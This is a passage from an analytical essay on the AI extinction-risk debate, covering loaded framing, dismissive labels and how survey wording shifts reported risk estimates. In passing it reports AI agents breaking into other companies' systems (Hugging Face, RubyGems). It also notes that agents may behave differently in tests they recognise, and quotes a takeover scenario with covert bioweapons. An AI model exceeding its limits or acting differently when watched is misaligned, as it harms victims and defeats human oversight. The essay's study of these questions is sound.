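Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument down differently. On their reading, critics claim that extinction talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They ask whether each of these is happening, whether extinction talk is the cause, and whether present harms get less attention as a result.

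Marcus claims that investors add billions whenever someone predicts doom. Funding for generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They are probably right about most of the money. But investors could also have been impressed by the news that ChatGPT's makers find the technology frightening, and neither Marcus nor his critics have measured that effect.

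They also doubt that executives owe their influence to talk of extinction, because tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, usually by playing risks down. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

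If talk of extinction does distract from present harms, whether it does more harm than good depends on the probability of extinction, as with the imaginary treaty. Suppose alarm about extinction delays a law against AI fraud by a year, and a million people lose their savings as a result. If the alarm also led to safety rules that cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9, that would justify the harm, but removing a one-in-a-billion chance would not.

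The last step of the argument therefore assumes that extinction is unlikely, which the argument itself can't show. Bender has a separate reason to think it unlikely, because she regards all-powerful AI as a fantasy. But someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent can accept that people neglect deepfakes and still reasonably want more talk of extinction.

Attention to one danger may increase attention to another. After a 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, the philosopher Huw Price asked in *Big bang, low bar* why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and the connections between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others. That is plausible for a voter who already distrusts AI companies, but less so for a committee that has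 time to draft only one bill.

### The reverse complaint

Some people who worry about extinction reply that the talk of distraction is itself a distraction. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* makes this argument, and says that laws already cover present harms while few rules deal with threats to the whole species. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. But a law doesn't always protect the people it covers. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software may never find out why, and so may never complain.

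The reverse complaint, that concern about present harms has held back preparation for larger ones, also needs evidence. Newsom's veto provides a little, because one of his reasons was that the bill covered only the biggest models, when smaller, specialised ones could prove just as disruptive. But he also feared that the bill would burden California's companies and slow innovation, an objection that could just as easily block a bill on bias.

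Campaigners who fear extinction may even gain support by talking about other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues, based on a test of messages on 1,063 people, that harms closer to home, such as lost work and damage to mental health, raise more concern about AI than extinction does. The paper predates Coxon's posts, which showed that a warning of extinction can still attract enormous attention, at least for a few weeks.

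### Measures that serve both concerns

The two groups want some of the same things, partly because present systems can contribute to larger disasters. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI could raise existential risks from other sources without becoming superintelligent. The kind of fake video that misleads voters today could mislead a government during a nuclear crisis. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Blake Richards and colleagues, Noema, 2023) concludes that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on present problems, without making extinction a global priority. This is true of some problems, but a rule against biased hiring software would do little to stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers.

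Requiring AI companies to report incidents would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents after OpenAI's became public. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used code repository, after outside researchers had discovered the attack. Prompt reports would let victims repair the damage and let people who fear an AI takeover see how often agents exceed their limits and what stops them.

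Outside audits could also help with both present harms and the risk of extinction, if they covered enough. An auditor who checks whether a lender's software unfairly turns down black applicants needs records of real loans. One who checks whether an agent stays within its limits needs to see how it behaves in long tests, including some it doesn't identify as tests. Rules that covered only the largest models would miss a small facial recognition program that gets innocent people arrested, and rules limited to products on sale would have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

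## How a dismissive question works

"Should Congress waste another week on robot doomsday?" and "Should Congress ignore a danger that could kill every voter?" could be about the same week of debate. The wording pushes people towards opposite views on whether to continue the debate, though neither question contains any evidence about AI.

### Frames, presuppositions and loaded questions

A frame is a choice of words or emphasis that favours one reading of the same facts. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition in 1993: people frame a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them stand out, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. For example, one newspaper could report the Hugging Face break-in as "AI agents attack company" and another as "OpenAI switched off safeguards before break-in". Both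 headlines would be accurate, but the first suggests that people need to control AI and the second that OpenAI should pay for the damage.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and anyone who answers a question directly seems to accept its presuppositions. Linguists often look for one by negating the sentence. "The company has stopped hiding its accidents" and "The company has not stopped hiding its accidents" both imply that it used to hide them. If a reporter asks its chief executive, "Have you stopped hiding your accidents?", she admits that the company hid them whether she answers yes or no.

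That is a loaded question, meaning one that presupposes something the person answering would dispute. To avoid accepting the presupposition, she has to reject the question ("We never hid any"), which may sound evasive even if her answer is true.

### The molehill question

The question "Is AGI risk making a mountain out of a molehill?" uses an idiom for treating a trivial problem as a huge one. The idiom has been in English since the sixteenth century.

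Asking whether people are making a mountain out of a molehill over AGI implies, before anyone has offered evidence, that the danger is small. It also leaves no room for probability, because a molehill certainly exists, whereas the dispute over AGI is mostly about whether an enormous harm will happen at all. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent thinks it is unlikely but would be a catastrophe. Answering yes would suggest that they think the danger is trivial, and answering no would suggest that they expect disaster.

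The word "overblown" also suggests a fault in whoever raised the alarm. Only people can exaggerate a risk, so the question is about those who warn of it. It implies that they are excitable, so someone like Coxon would have to defend his temperament before he could discuss AI.

Finally, the worried side has to prove that the molehill is a mountain, while the person asking has to prove nothing. It can be fair to expect more proof from people who want something with serious drawbacks, such as a treaty that delays new medicines. But requiring them to prove there is a mountain sets the standard too high, because a danger can justify precautions without being probable. For example, it is sensible to install smoke alarms even though most homes never have a serious fire.

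Strictly speaking, this question is less loaded than the one about hidden accidents. People can answer no without agreeing that the danger is small, because "She isn't making a mountain out of a molehill" usually means that the problem is serious. "Why do people make such a mountain out of the AGI molehill?" is fully loaded, because anyone who answers it directly accepts that people are exaggerating, which nobody has demonstrated.

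### Other ways to ask

"Is AGI risk overblown?" is fairer, since it doesn't compare the danger to anything tiny or suggest that worried people are hysterical. But it covers only overestimation, so people who think the public underestimates the risk and people who think the public has it about right both have to answer no. "Overblown" also implies that there is a prevailing estimate, although AI researchers' estimates range from almost zero to 100 per cent.

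"Will AGI kill us all?" assumes that somebody will build AGI, and it leaves out every disaster with survivors. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists kill 100 million people can truthfully answer no. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can also truthfully answer no, because he thinks it probably won't happen, but his answer would mislead listeners about what he believes.

"How large is the risk from AGI?" is the best of these questions for most purposes because people can answer it with anything from zero to near-certainty. Some critics would still object to it. Ball thinks the percentages are beside the point, and a critic who replies to "10 per cent" with "1 per cent" has arguably accepted the insiders' way of discussing the subject. Talking Points Memo complains that people assign probabilities to things they have no means of estimating. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’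 is the new Covid panic*, objects to treating AI as a single thing. He sees it as a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security.

These are good reasons to distrust precise figures and to ask which systems someone means, but they don't remove the need to estimate the risk. A legislator who votes against a safety law because nobody can know the odds is still acting as if the risk were too small to justify the law.

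### Labels and ridicule

The most common label for people who fear extinction is "doomer". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* applies it to supporters of a treaty banning superintelligence, and says that "the doomers" seriously misrepresent the risks. Others use it for anyone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent who wants better testing. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which claim the writer is rejecting. The word isn't always hostile, though. Singal, who takes the danger seriously, uses it in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* simply as a name for Yudkowsky's camp.

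Labels also hide mixed opinions. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, like Pinker and Marcus, was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was terrified of how powerful such systems would become. Neither "doomer" nor "sceptic" would describe him well.

Religious labels such as "cult" suggest that worried people hold their views on faith. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), published eight days after Coxon resigned, has section headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Duncan has a serious purpose, though. He accuses the community around Yudkowsky of fostering abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and says this matters because its alumni now want the public to trust them on AI. If he is right, people should be careful about giving those alumni power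 or taking their word for anything. But their conduct is not evidence about whether training gives AI unwanted aims, and someone with no connection to them could make the same argument about training.

Ridicule can be empty or can contain an argument, sometimes in the same article. Defector jokes about the fear that Claude will hack a smart refrigerator and tell it to eat its owner, which doesn't answer anything Coxon or Hubinger said. It also announces a 2 per cent chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment within a decade, and urges readers to throw money at blogs. The second joke makes the fair point that anyone can attach a percentage to any story. That is a good reply to a warning supported only by a number, but someone who gives reasons for the number needs a different answer.

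Pinker makes a similar point more briefly. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) quotes him as calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". People worried about AGI use ridicule too, as Alexander did when he cited the mock proof that no machine could be larger than a person.

A critic can mock estimates of the risk and still take the danger seriously. Talking Points Memo likens the percentages to late-night talk in a student dormitory, but concludes that Coxon's warning is "not something to laugh off".

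### Science fiction and past panics

Another way to dismiss the fear is to say that it comes from films. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (September 2026), Marx agreed with anyone who thought the warning sounded like the plot of a science fiction blockbuster. Kaplan told Mounk that people worry mainly because the entertainment industry has bombarded them with such stories for years, though he conceded he couldn't categorically rule out extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found two speakers who blamed fiction and culture. A third blamed the anxiety of prominent male scientists who are used to being the smartest people around.

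Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, 31 years before Hiroshima. Films have made a robot uprising easy to picture and therefore easy to overrate, so people have good reason to distrust their own sense of dread. But the films are a poor reason to reject an argument about how training works, because that argument doesn't depend on them.

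Mounk mentioned the complication that the enormous amounts of text used to train AI models include science fiction. Some people have argued that models may learn from those stories how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, fiction would contribute to the danger.

The effect of comparing AI to a past panic depends heavily on what the audience thinks of that episode. Lind's headline about a "Covid panic" will reassure readers who think governments overreacted to Covid. But the disease killed at least 7 million people, so others could take the same comparison as a reason to prepare. People often make a similar comparison with Y2K without mentioning the repairs made to computer systems. Lind's opening argument is about remedies and doesn't depend on the Covid comparison. He says that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, and notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, President Biden's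 competition regulator, have both said something similar.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a fuller case from history. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that people expected to destroy civilization, and observes that civilization is still here. It also grants that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. The list is a good reason not to believe in an apocalypse merely because many people do. It is weaker evidence that AI is safe, partly because nuclear war could still happen and partly because, as with the collider, only survivors can look back at past predictions.

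Palladium's history also counts against the common idea that people panic about every new technology. It finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution. Even after 1860, when trains and electric light were changing daily life in the cities, the closest example it finds is intellectuals' worry that coal would run out. So the fear of AI can't simply be a reflex response to any powerful invention.

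### Alarmist wording

A statement can be alarming without being alarmist, though Singal writes that there is "no non-alarmist way" to say that AI might kill every one of us. A doctor is right to alarm a patient by telling him that an operation carries a 10 per cent risk of death, if the figure is sound. She would be alarmist if she told him only that the operation kills people. Singal's own sentence is alarming, but by writing "might" he avoids claiming more certainty than he has.

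Some titles leave out the "might". Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their book *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The word "why" presupposes that it would, just as the title of Mounk's interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, presupposes that it won't. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that it would, so their title matches their view, but someone who sees only the cover doesn't learn how many experts disagree with them.

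Vivid scenes are another device. Pinker opens his November essay with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*, in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, such as sailors in submarines and people hiding in bunkers. Each detail makes the story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as written. The details also let critics check the story. The drones, for instance, account for the survivors who make extinction by disease so hard to achieve. But a reader can remember such details without learning how probable any of them are.

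Speakers can also appeal to the fear of insiders. When Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball uses this exchange to show how little journalists have questioned such claims. Viewers would have learned more if Derbyshire had asked how Hinton reached his view and which step of the argument he was least sure of.

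People who worry about AGI use labels too. The Nation has called sceptics "AI risk deniers" in a headline, and *Why They Disagree* found six speakers who argued that complacency and denial are holding back work on safety. "Denial" presupposes that the danger is real. Some sceptics may well be complacent, but showing that requires first showing that there is something to worry about.

### "Preposterous" and "paranoid"

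The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander began partly over wording. On 20 September Alexander told Pinker that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker replied in his open letter that he had never called Alexander paranoid, and that people should not confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. He stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios, including the paper-clip story.

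He is right that the words differ in what they describe. "Preposterous" can describe a claim, and anyone who uses it can go on to explain what is wrong with the claim, while "paranoid" describes a person and suggests that his fear isn't based on evidence. Even if that were true of Alexander, his arguments could still be sound.

But Alexander also accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people worried about AGI are scared only because they are male, can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and should be laughed out of the room. Pinker called the accusation puzzling. If he did pass on such remarks, the distinction between ideas and people would not excuse him, because those remarks are about people.

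Pinker's harsh words about ideas often summarise arguments he has made at length. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* records that in 2023 he wrote to Hanania about "fantastical scenarios" of AI disaster. He gave reasons in that exchange and elsewhere. He thought people who expect superintelligence treated IQ as a magic potion that a mind can have in any amount. In an earlier passage that Hanania quotes, he compared general intelligence to an overall score in the pentathlon, which nobody could use to build a "superathlete". Whether or not the comparison succeeds, he used "fantastical" as shorthand for a conclusion he had argued for.

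A harsh word starts to replace the argument when it is applied to more than the argument covers. Pinker separates intelligence from the desire for power, which is a serious objection to stories in which an AI wants to rule. It is a much weaker objection to one in which an AI helps a terrorist make a virus, and Pinker himself takes bioterrorism seriously. So the claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous" needs more support than his case against the paper-clip story. *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes an earlier, related complaint by Phil Torres, who accused Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men" in his 2018 book while ignoring or misrepresenting the strongest ideas.

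The audience matters too. Readers of Pinker's 2022 exchange with Aaronson know the reasons behind "preposterous", but someone who sees only the word in a social media post has to take it on trust or look for the reasons.

Alexander and Pinker later used the same mocking question. Alexander wrote that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words aloud on a stage and asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker made "Really? Really?" the heading above the extinction scene from *AI 2027*. Each was inviting an audience to find something absurd without saying what was wrong with it. Both essays go on to give arguments, but Robbins may be right that the public sees a frightened man and a calm man and has little idea what they disagree about.

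### Why a dismissive answer can still be right

Bad framing doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for better evidence. For example, if a nervous passenger says the plane is going to crash and the man beside him says, "Don't be ridiculous," the reply is rude and offers no evidence, but it is almost certainly right.

Nobody can answer every alarm at length. Someone can announce in a minute that a new technology will end the world, but an expert may need a week to explain why it won't. A government office that spent a week on each of 1,000 such warnings a year would need about 20 people working on nothing else. So people rely on quick signs, such as whether the person giving the warning has been right before, whether he explains how the harm would happen, and whether anyone who knows the subject agrees with him. Kaplan makes this sort of judgement when he compares AI risk to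 an alien landing. He can't prove that aliens won't land tomorrow, but he sensibly spends no time on the possibility.

It is reasonable to quickly dismiss a warning that fails all of those checks, but the warning about AGI passes at least some of them. Its defenders describe how an AI could develop unwanted aims, and many AI researchers take the danger seriously. They may all be wrong, but a sceptic now has to explain why. Many sceptics have done so, and anyone short of time can cite their arguments.

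### Restating the sentence

A reader can deal with a slanted sentence from either side by restating it as a claim with a probability, a harm and a date, then asking what evidence the speaker gave for that claim. If the speaker gave no number, the reader can use a rough phrase such as "less than one in a thousand", as long as the speaker would accept it.

The harm often needs the most careful definition. Swoboda and colleagues found vague terms on both sides of the debate. In a 2023 article, for example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. It helps to ask how many people would die, or what exactly humanity would lose.

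Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reproduces a dismissive passage that Pinker wrote in 2023. He says that discussions of AI as an existential threat have lost touch with every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". In his view, worried people pile one dubious assumption on another until they are far beyond anything plausible, which he calls an occupational hazard for a community that prides itself on "raw brainpower".

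This can be restated roughly as "The chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is too small to plan for." The harm is clear, but Pinker gives no date or number. The restatement omits his remark about brainpower because it concerns the people involved rather than the risk. He does make a real argument, that a conclusion becomes less certain with every doubtful step, but how much less depends on how doubtful the steps are. Six steps with a 50 per cent chance each give a result of about 1.6 per cent, while six steps at 90 per cent give 53 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust near-certainty of doom. To show that the risk is negligible, Pinker would need to say which assumptions are dubious and how dubious they are, as he has tried to do elsewhere.

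Coxon's posts include an alarmist passage. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." This specifies the harm (everyone's death) and the date (about 2030), but not the probability, since "could" might mean 1 per cent or 60. His evidence is what his colleagues believe, which is a reason to ask them for their arguments. His comparison with other activities also requires estimates of the danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and he gives none in those sentences.

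In his reply, Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent, but over the next decade, which ends in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would be only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. It would be lower still if most of the danger came later, which is likely if Hubinger is right that current models pose no threat of extinction. Combining the two posts into "a 10 per cent chance by 2030" therefore more than doubles the risk by that date. Four per cent would still be an extraordinary risk. Hubinger gave a number, a harm and a date, which is more than most people in this debate provide, but he didn't give his reasons for the number.

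## How wording changes the risk people report

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the molehill phrase, or even the word "overblown", changes how large people think the risk from AGI is. Psychologists and pollsters have tested many other wordings, some of them about AI, but those results allow only an educated guess. They do not establish that the molehill question makes the public complacent.

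Suppose a pollster asks one group for the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, rewords the question for a second group, and gets a typical answer of 10 per cent instead of 2. The new wording may have changed what people believe, for example by mentioning a danger they had never considered. It may have changed only the number they report, since someone who vaguely thinks "unlikely, but possible" could answer either 2 or 10 per cent. Or the second group may have answered a different question, perhaps because the new wording led them to include attacks by terrorists using AI. A newspaper would report all three as a rise in public fear, although the wording persuaded people only in the first case.

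### Experiments on other subjects

In the best-known framing experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first programme would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. When told that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

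In 2014 a project called Many Labs repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at about half the original size. Psychologists still disagree about what causes it. David Mandel found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than the researchers intended. In his experiments the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200". Other researchers have since found the effect even with "exactly".

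Leading questions, whose wording hints at an answer, can also affect what people say about something they have seen. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students estimated just over 40 miles an hour when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other, and about 32 when it said they "contacted" each other. In a second experiment, 150 students watched a crash. Loftus and Palmer asked 50 of them about the cars' speed using the word "smashed" and another 50 using "hit". A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group.

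The delay suggests that the wording changed what the students believed, since a student who had only picked a higher speed to fit the question would have had no reason to remember glass later. Other psychologists have argued that misleading information can influence an answer without altering the memory. A hint might influence answers about AGI even more, because these students had watched the crash themselves and no one has observed a superintelligence, but this is an inference.

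Asking people whether they agree with a statement can mislead, because many will agree with whatever the pollster puts to them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. About 60 per cent of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a comparable group, about 57 per cent agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. When pollsters asked which of the two was more to blame, 46 per cent chose individuals. So a poll in which 57 per cent agree that "fears about AGI are overblown" would not show that most people think so, because the same public might also agree that "people underestimate the danger from AGI".

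The answers a survey offers matter too. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16 per cent chose the highest. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", about 38 per cent chose a higher one. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was normal and placed themselves near it, even though they knew their own habits far better than anyone knows the future of AI.

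The research closest to the molehill idiom is on metaphors. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Both versions of the report gave the same statistics, but one called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. About three-quarters of those who read the beast version proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read the virus version.

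In four follow-up experiments published in 2014, Gerard Steen and two colleagues added a version with no metaphor and found no effect of the metaphor on which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinion on crime had changed since their first study and that people now responded differently to some of the policy options. After adjusting for these changes, they again found an effect, but a smaller one. These experiments suggest that a single metaphor can sometimes influence people slightly. The findings apply imperfectly to "molehill", which directly describes how big the problem is, whereas "beast" and "virus" only hint at a remedy.

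### From 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of wording on estimates of AI risk. It surveyed 912 college graduates in addition to the experts and superforecasters in its tournament. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

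The Institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. It gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming president of the United States, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million.

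The second figure is 600,000 times smaller than the first, which lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. Someone who accepted the first figure would support the imaginary treaty that halves the risk but causes 50 million deaths, while someone who accepted the second would find it absurd.

The examples contained no information about AI, so these people are very unlikely to have learned in the meantime that it was 600,000 times safer than they had thought. A change in how they reported the risk explains the result much better. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people often don't know the difference between 2 per cent and 1 in 300,000. His team later repeated the exercise without the example with the lowest probability, and several people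 chose the lowest number on offer. They may have meant only that the risk was as small as any the researchers could name.

Sceptics can reasonably use this result against surveys that report a few per cent. If a member of the public thinks there is hardly any chance of extinction but writes 1 or 2 per cent because those look like the smallest respectable answers, the response will imply tens of millions of expected deaths. Karger gives an example of a similar mismatch between words and numbers. He says a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist, then put it at perhaps 15 per cent.

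But there is no better reason to treat the lower figure as what people really think. On the new scale, the same people put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 in 15 million. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a roughly 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out by 2100 from natural causes alone. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but few people seem likely to defend 1 in 15 million after thinking about it.

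The Institute also changed two things at once, adding the examples and replacing percentages with odds, so nobody knows how much each contributed. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader argued that odds alone would lower the answers, because people usually see percentages in elections and odds in lotteries. Another thought a list of very rare events would have a larger effect. A survey could help separate the two effects by giving one group the same examples as percentages and another group more ordinary examples, such as the roll of a die.

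Comparisons can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After he mentioned lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. Researchers hope to find the best way of asking about rare events by checking such guesses against death records, but no such records exist for extinction.

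When that interview appeared in 2024, the Institute had not tried the new scale on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would lower the experts' estimate from 3 per cent to about 1 in 20,000.

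### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has tested whether wording affects researchers too. Its 2023 survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, randomly assigned each person one of three questions about extinction, so differences between the groups' answers are unlikely to come from who was in each group.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
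| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, at 10 per cent rather than 5. The 2022 survey had found the same medians in much smaller groups. As with the earthquake and the flood, naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

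Here too, the means are a better guide than the medians. The means differ by only about 3 points, though that is still more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. The result is not evidence that rewording the question could make calm researchers frightened.

Another question in the same survey had a larger effect on the mean. Researchers had to assume that AI able to outdo people at every task would one day exist, and divide 100 per cent among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the first extinction question. The lower figure is surprising, because this question took the existence of such AI for granted. Researchers may have given the worst outcome a lower percentage because they also had to consider good and middling outcomes, which a question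 about extinction alone leaves out.

Wording has had an even larger effect on the dates researchers forecast. AI Impacts asked half of them when AI would have a given chance, such as 50 per cent, of outdoing people at every task. It asked the others how likely this was within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The two forms should give the same forecast, but researchers asked for years put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported an earlier survey, found such differences in all its forecasting questions but no clear evidence on which form is more accurate.

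When AI Impacts asked researchers about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some may then have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although the question was about what would be possible. That would explain part of the 69-year gap.

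A sceptic can therefore say that AI researchers expect full automation next century, a worried person can say they expect it by the 2040s, and both can be quoting the same survey accurately. Each should give both figures.

Not every change of wording matters. AI Impacts asked researchers whether society should give AI safety research more priority, after showing them a list of examples. For one group, the list also included research on bias. This made no detectable difference to the answers, and 70 per cent of researchers wanted more priority for safety research.

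### Style compared with content

Critics often complain that describing AI as if it were human, with phrases such as "the model thinks", makes it seem more powerful or frightening than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Each read one of two versions. One said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

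The human-sounding language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 measures, including whether people might lose control of AI and whether AI does society more harm than good. When they combined the results for both kinds of technology, the evidence favoured "no difference" on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading descriptions of AI as thinking, wanting and deciding.

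A fifth group of 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, a set of published articles warning of catastrophe. One passage said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers took a worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on society fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the measure most relevant to AGI risk.

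Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's content may matter more than its style. Their experiment supports this, but less firmly than it first appears. They compared the Doomsday group's answers only with its own earlier ones, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have prompted gloomier answers. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing.

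The molehill phrase adds no facts about AI, so the experiment on human-sounding language is a reason to expect it to have little effect on the risk people report. But the phrase also describes the size of the danger, which neither neutral version did.

### An hour of argument

The Harvard audience that gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent answered the same questions again at the end of the March 2026 event. Between the two surveys, Nate Soares summarised the case in his book for 13 minutes, then answered objections from a moderator, Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean rose to 56.9 per cent among the 89 people who completed both surveys, about half of those present. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

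People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers after an hour spent mainly with one side's best-known advocate.

Since the wording stayed the same, this is better evidence of how arguments affect people's answers than of how framing does. Some people probably changed their minds because they heard reasons they didn't know before. But Soares is one of the survey's two authors, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked a month later whether the change lasted. Soares and his coauthor acknowledge that people who had just listened to a warning may have felt some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously.

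The form also made high answers easy to give. It offered seven ranges, only one of them below 5 per cent, and labelled 5 to 20 per cent "unlikely" and 20 to 40 per cent "possible but unlikely". A person who thought extinction was unlikely but had no figure in mind could tick either, and the analysis would record the midpoint, 12.5 or 30 per cent. Respondents also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which largely rules out government intervention. The AI Impacts question did not include that assumption, so part of the gap between this audience's answers and those of AI researchers may come from the wording rather than from how worried each group is.

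### What polls of the public ask

Depending on the question, a poll can show that almost nobody or almost everybody takes extinction from AI seriously.

For *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory used an open question. It asked roughly 300 people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and 24 per cent mentioned AI, robots or computers. In an American poll that offered a list of threats instead, 4 per cent picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, while 42 per cent picked nuclear war.

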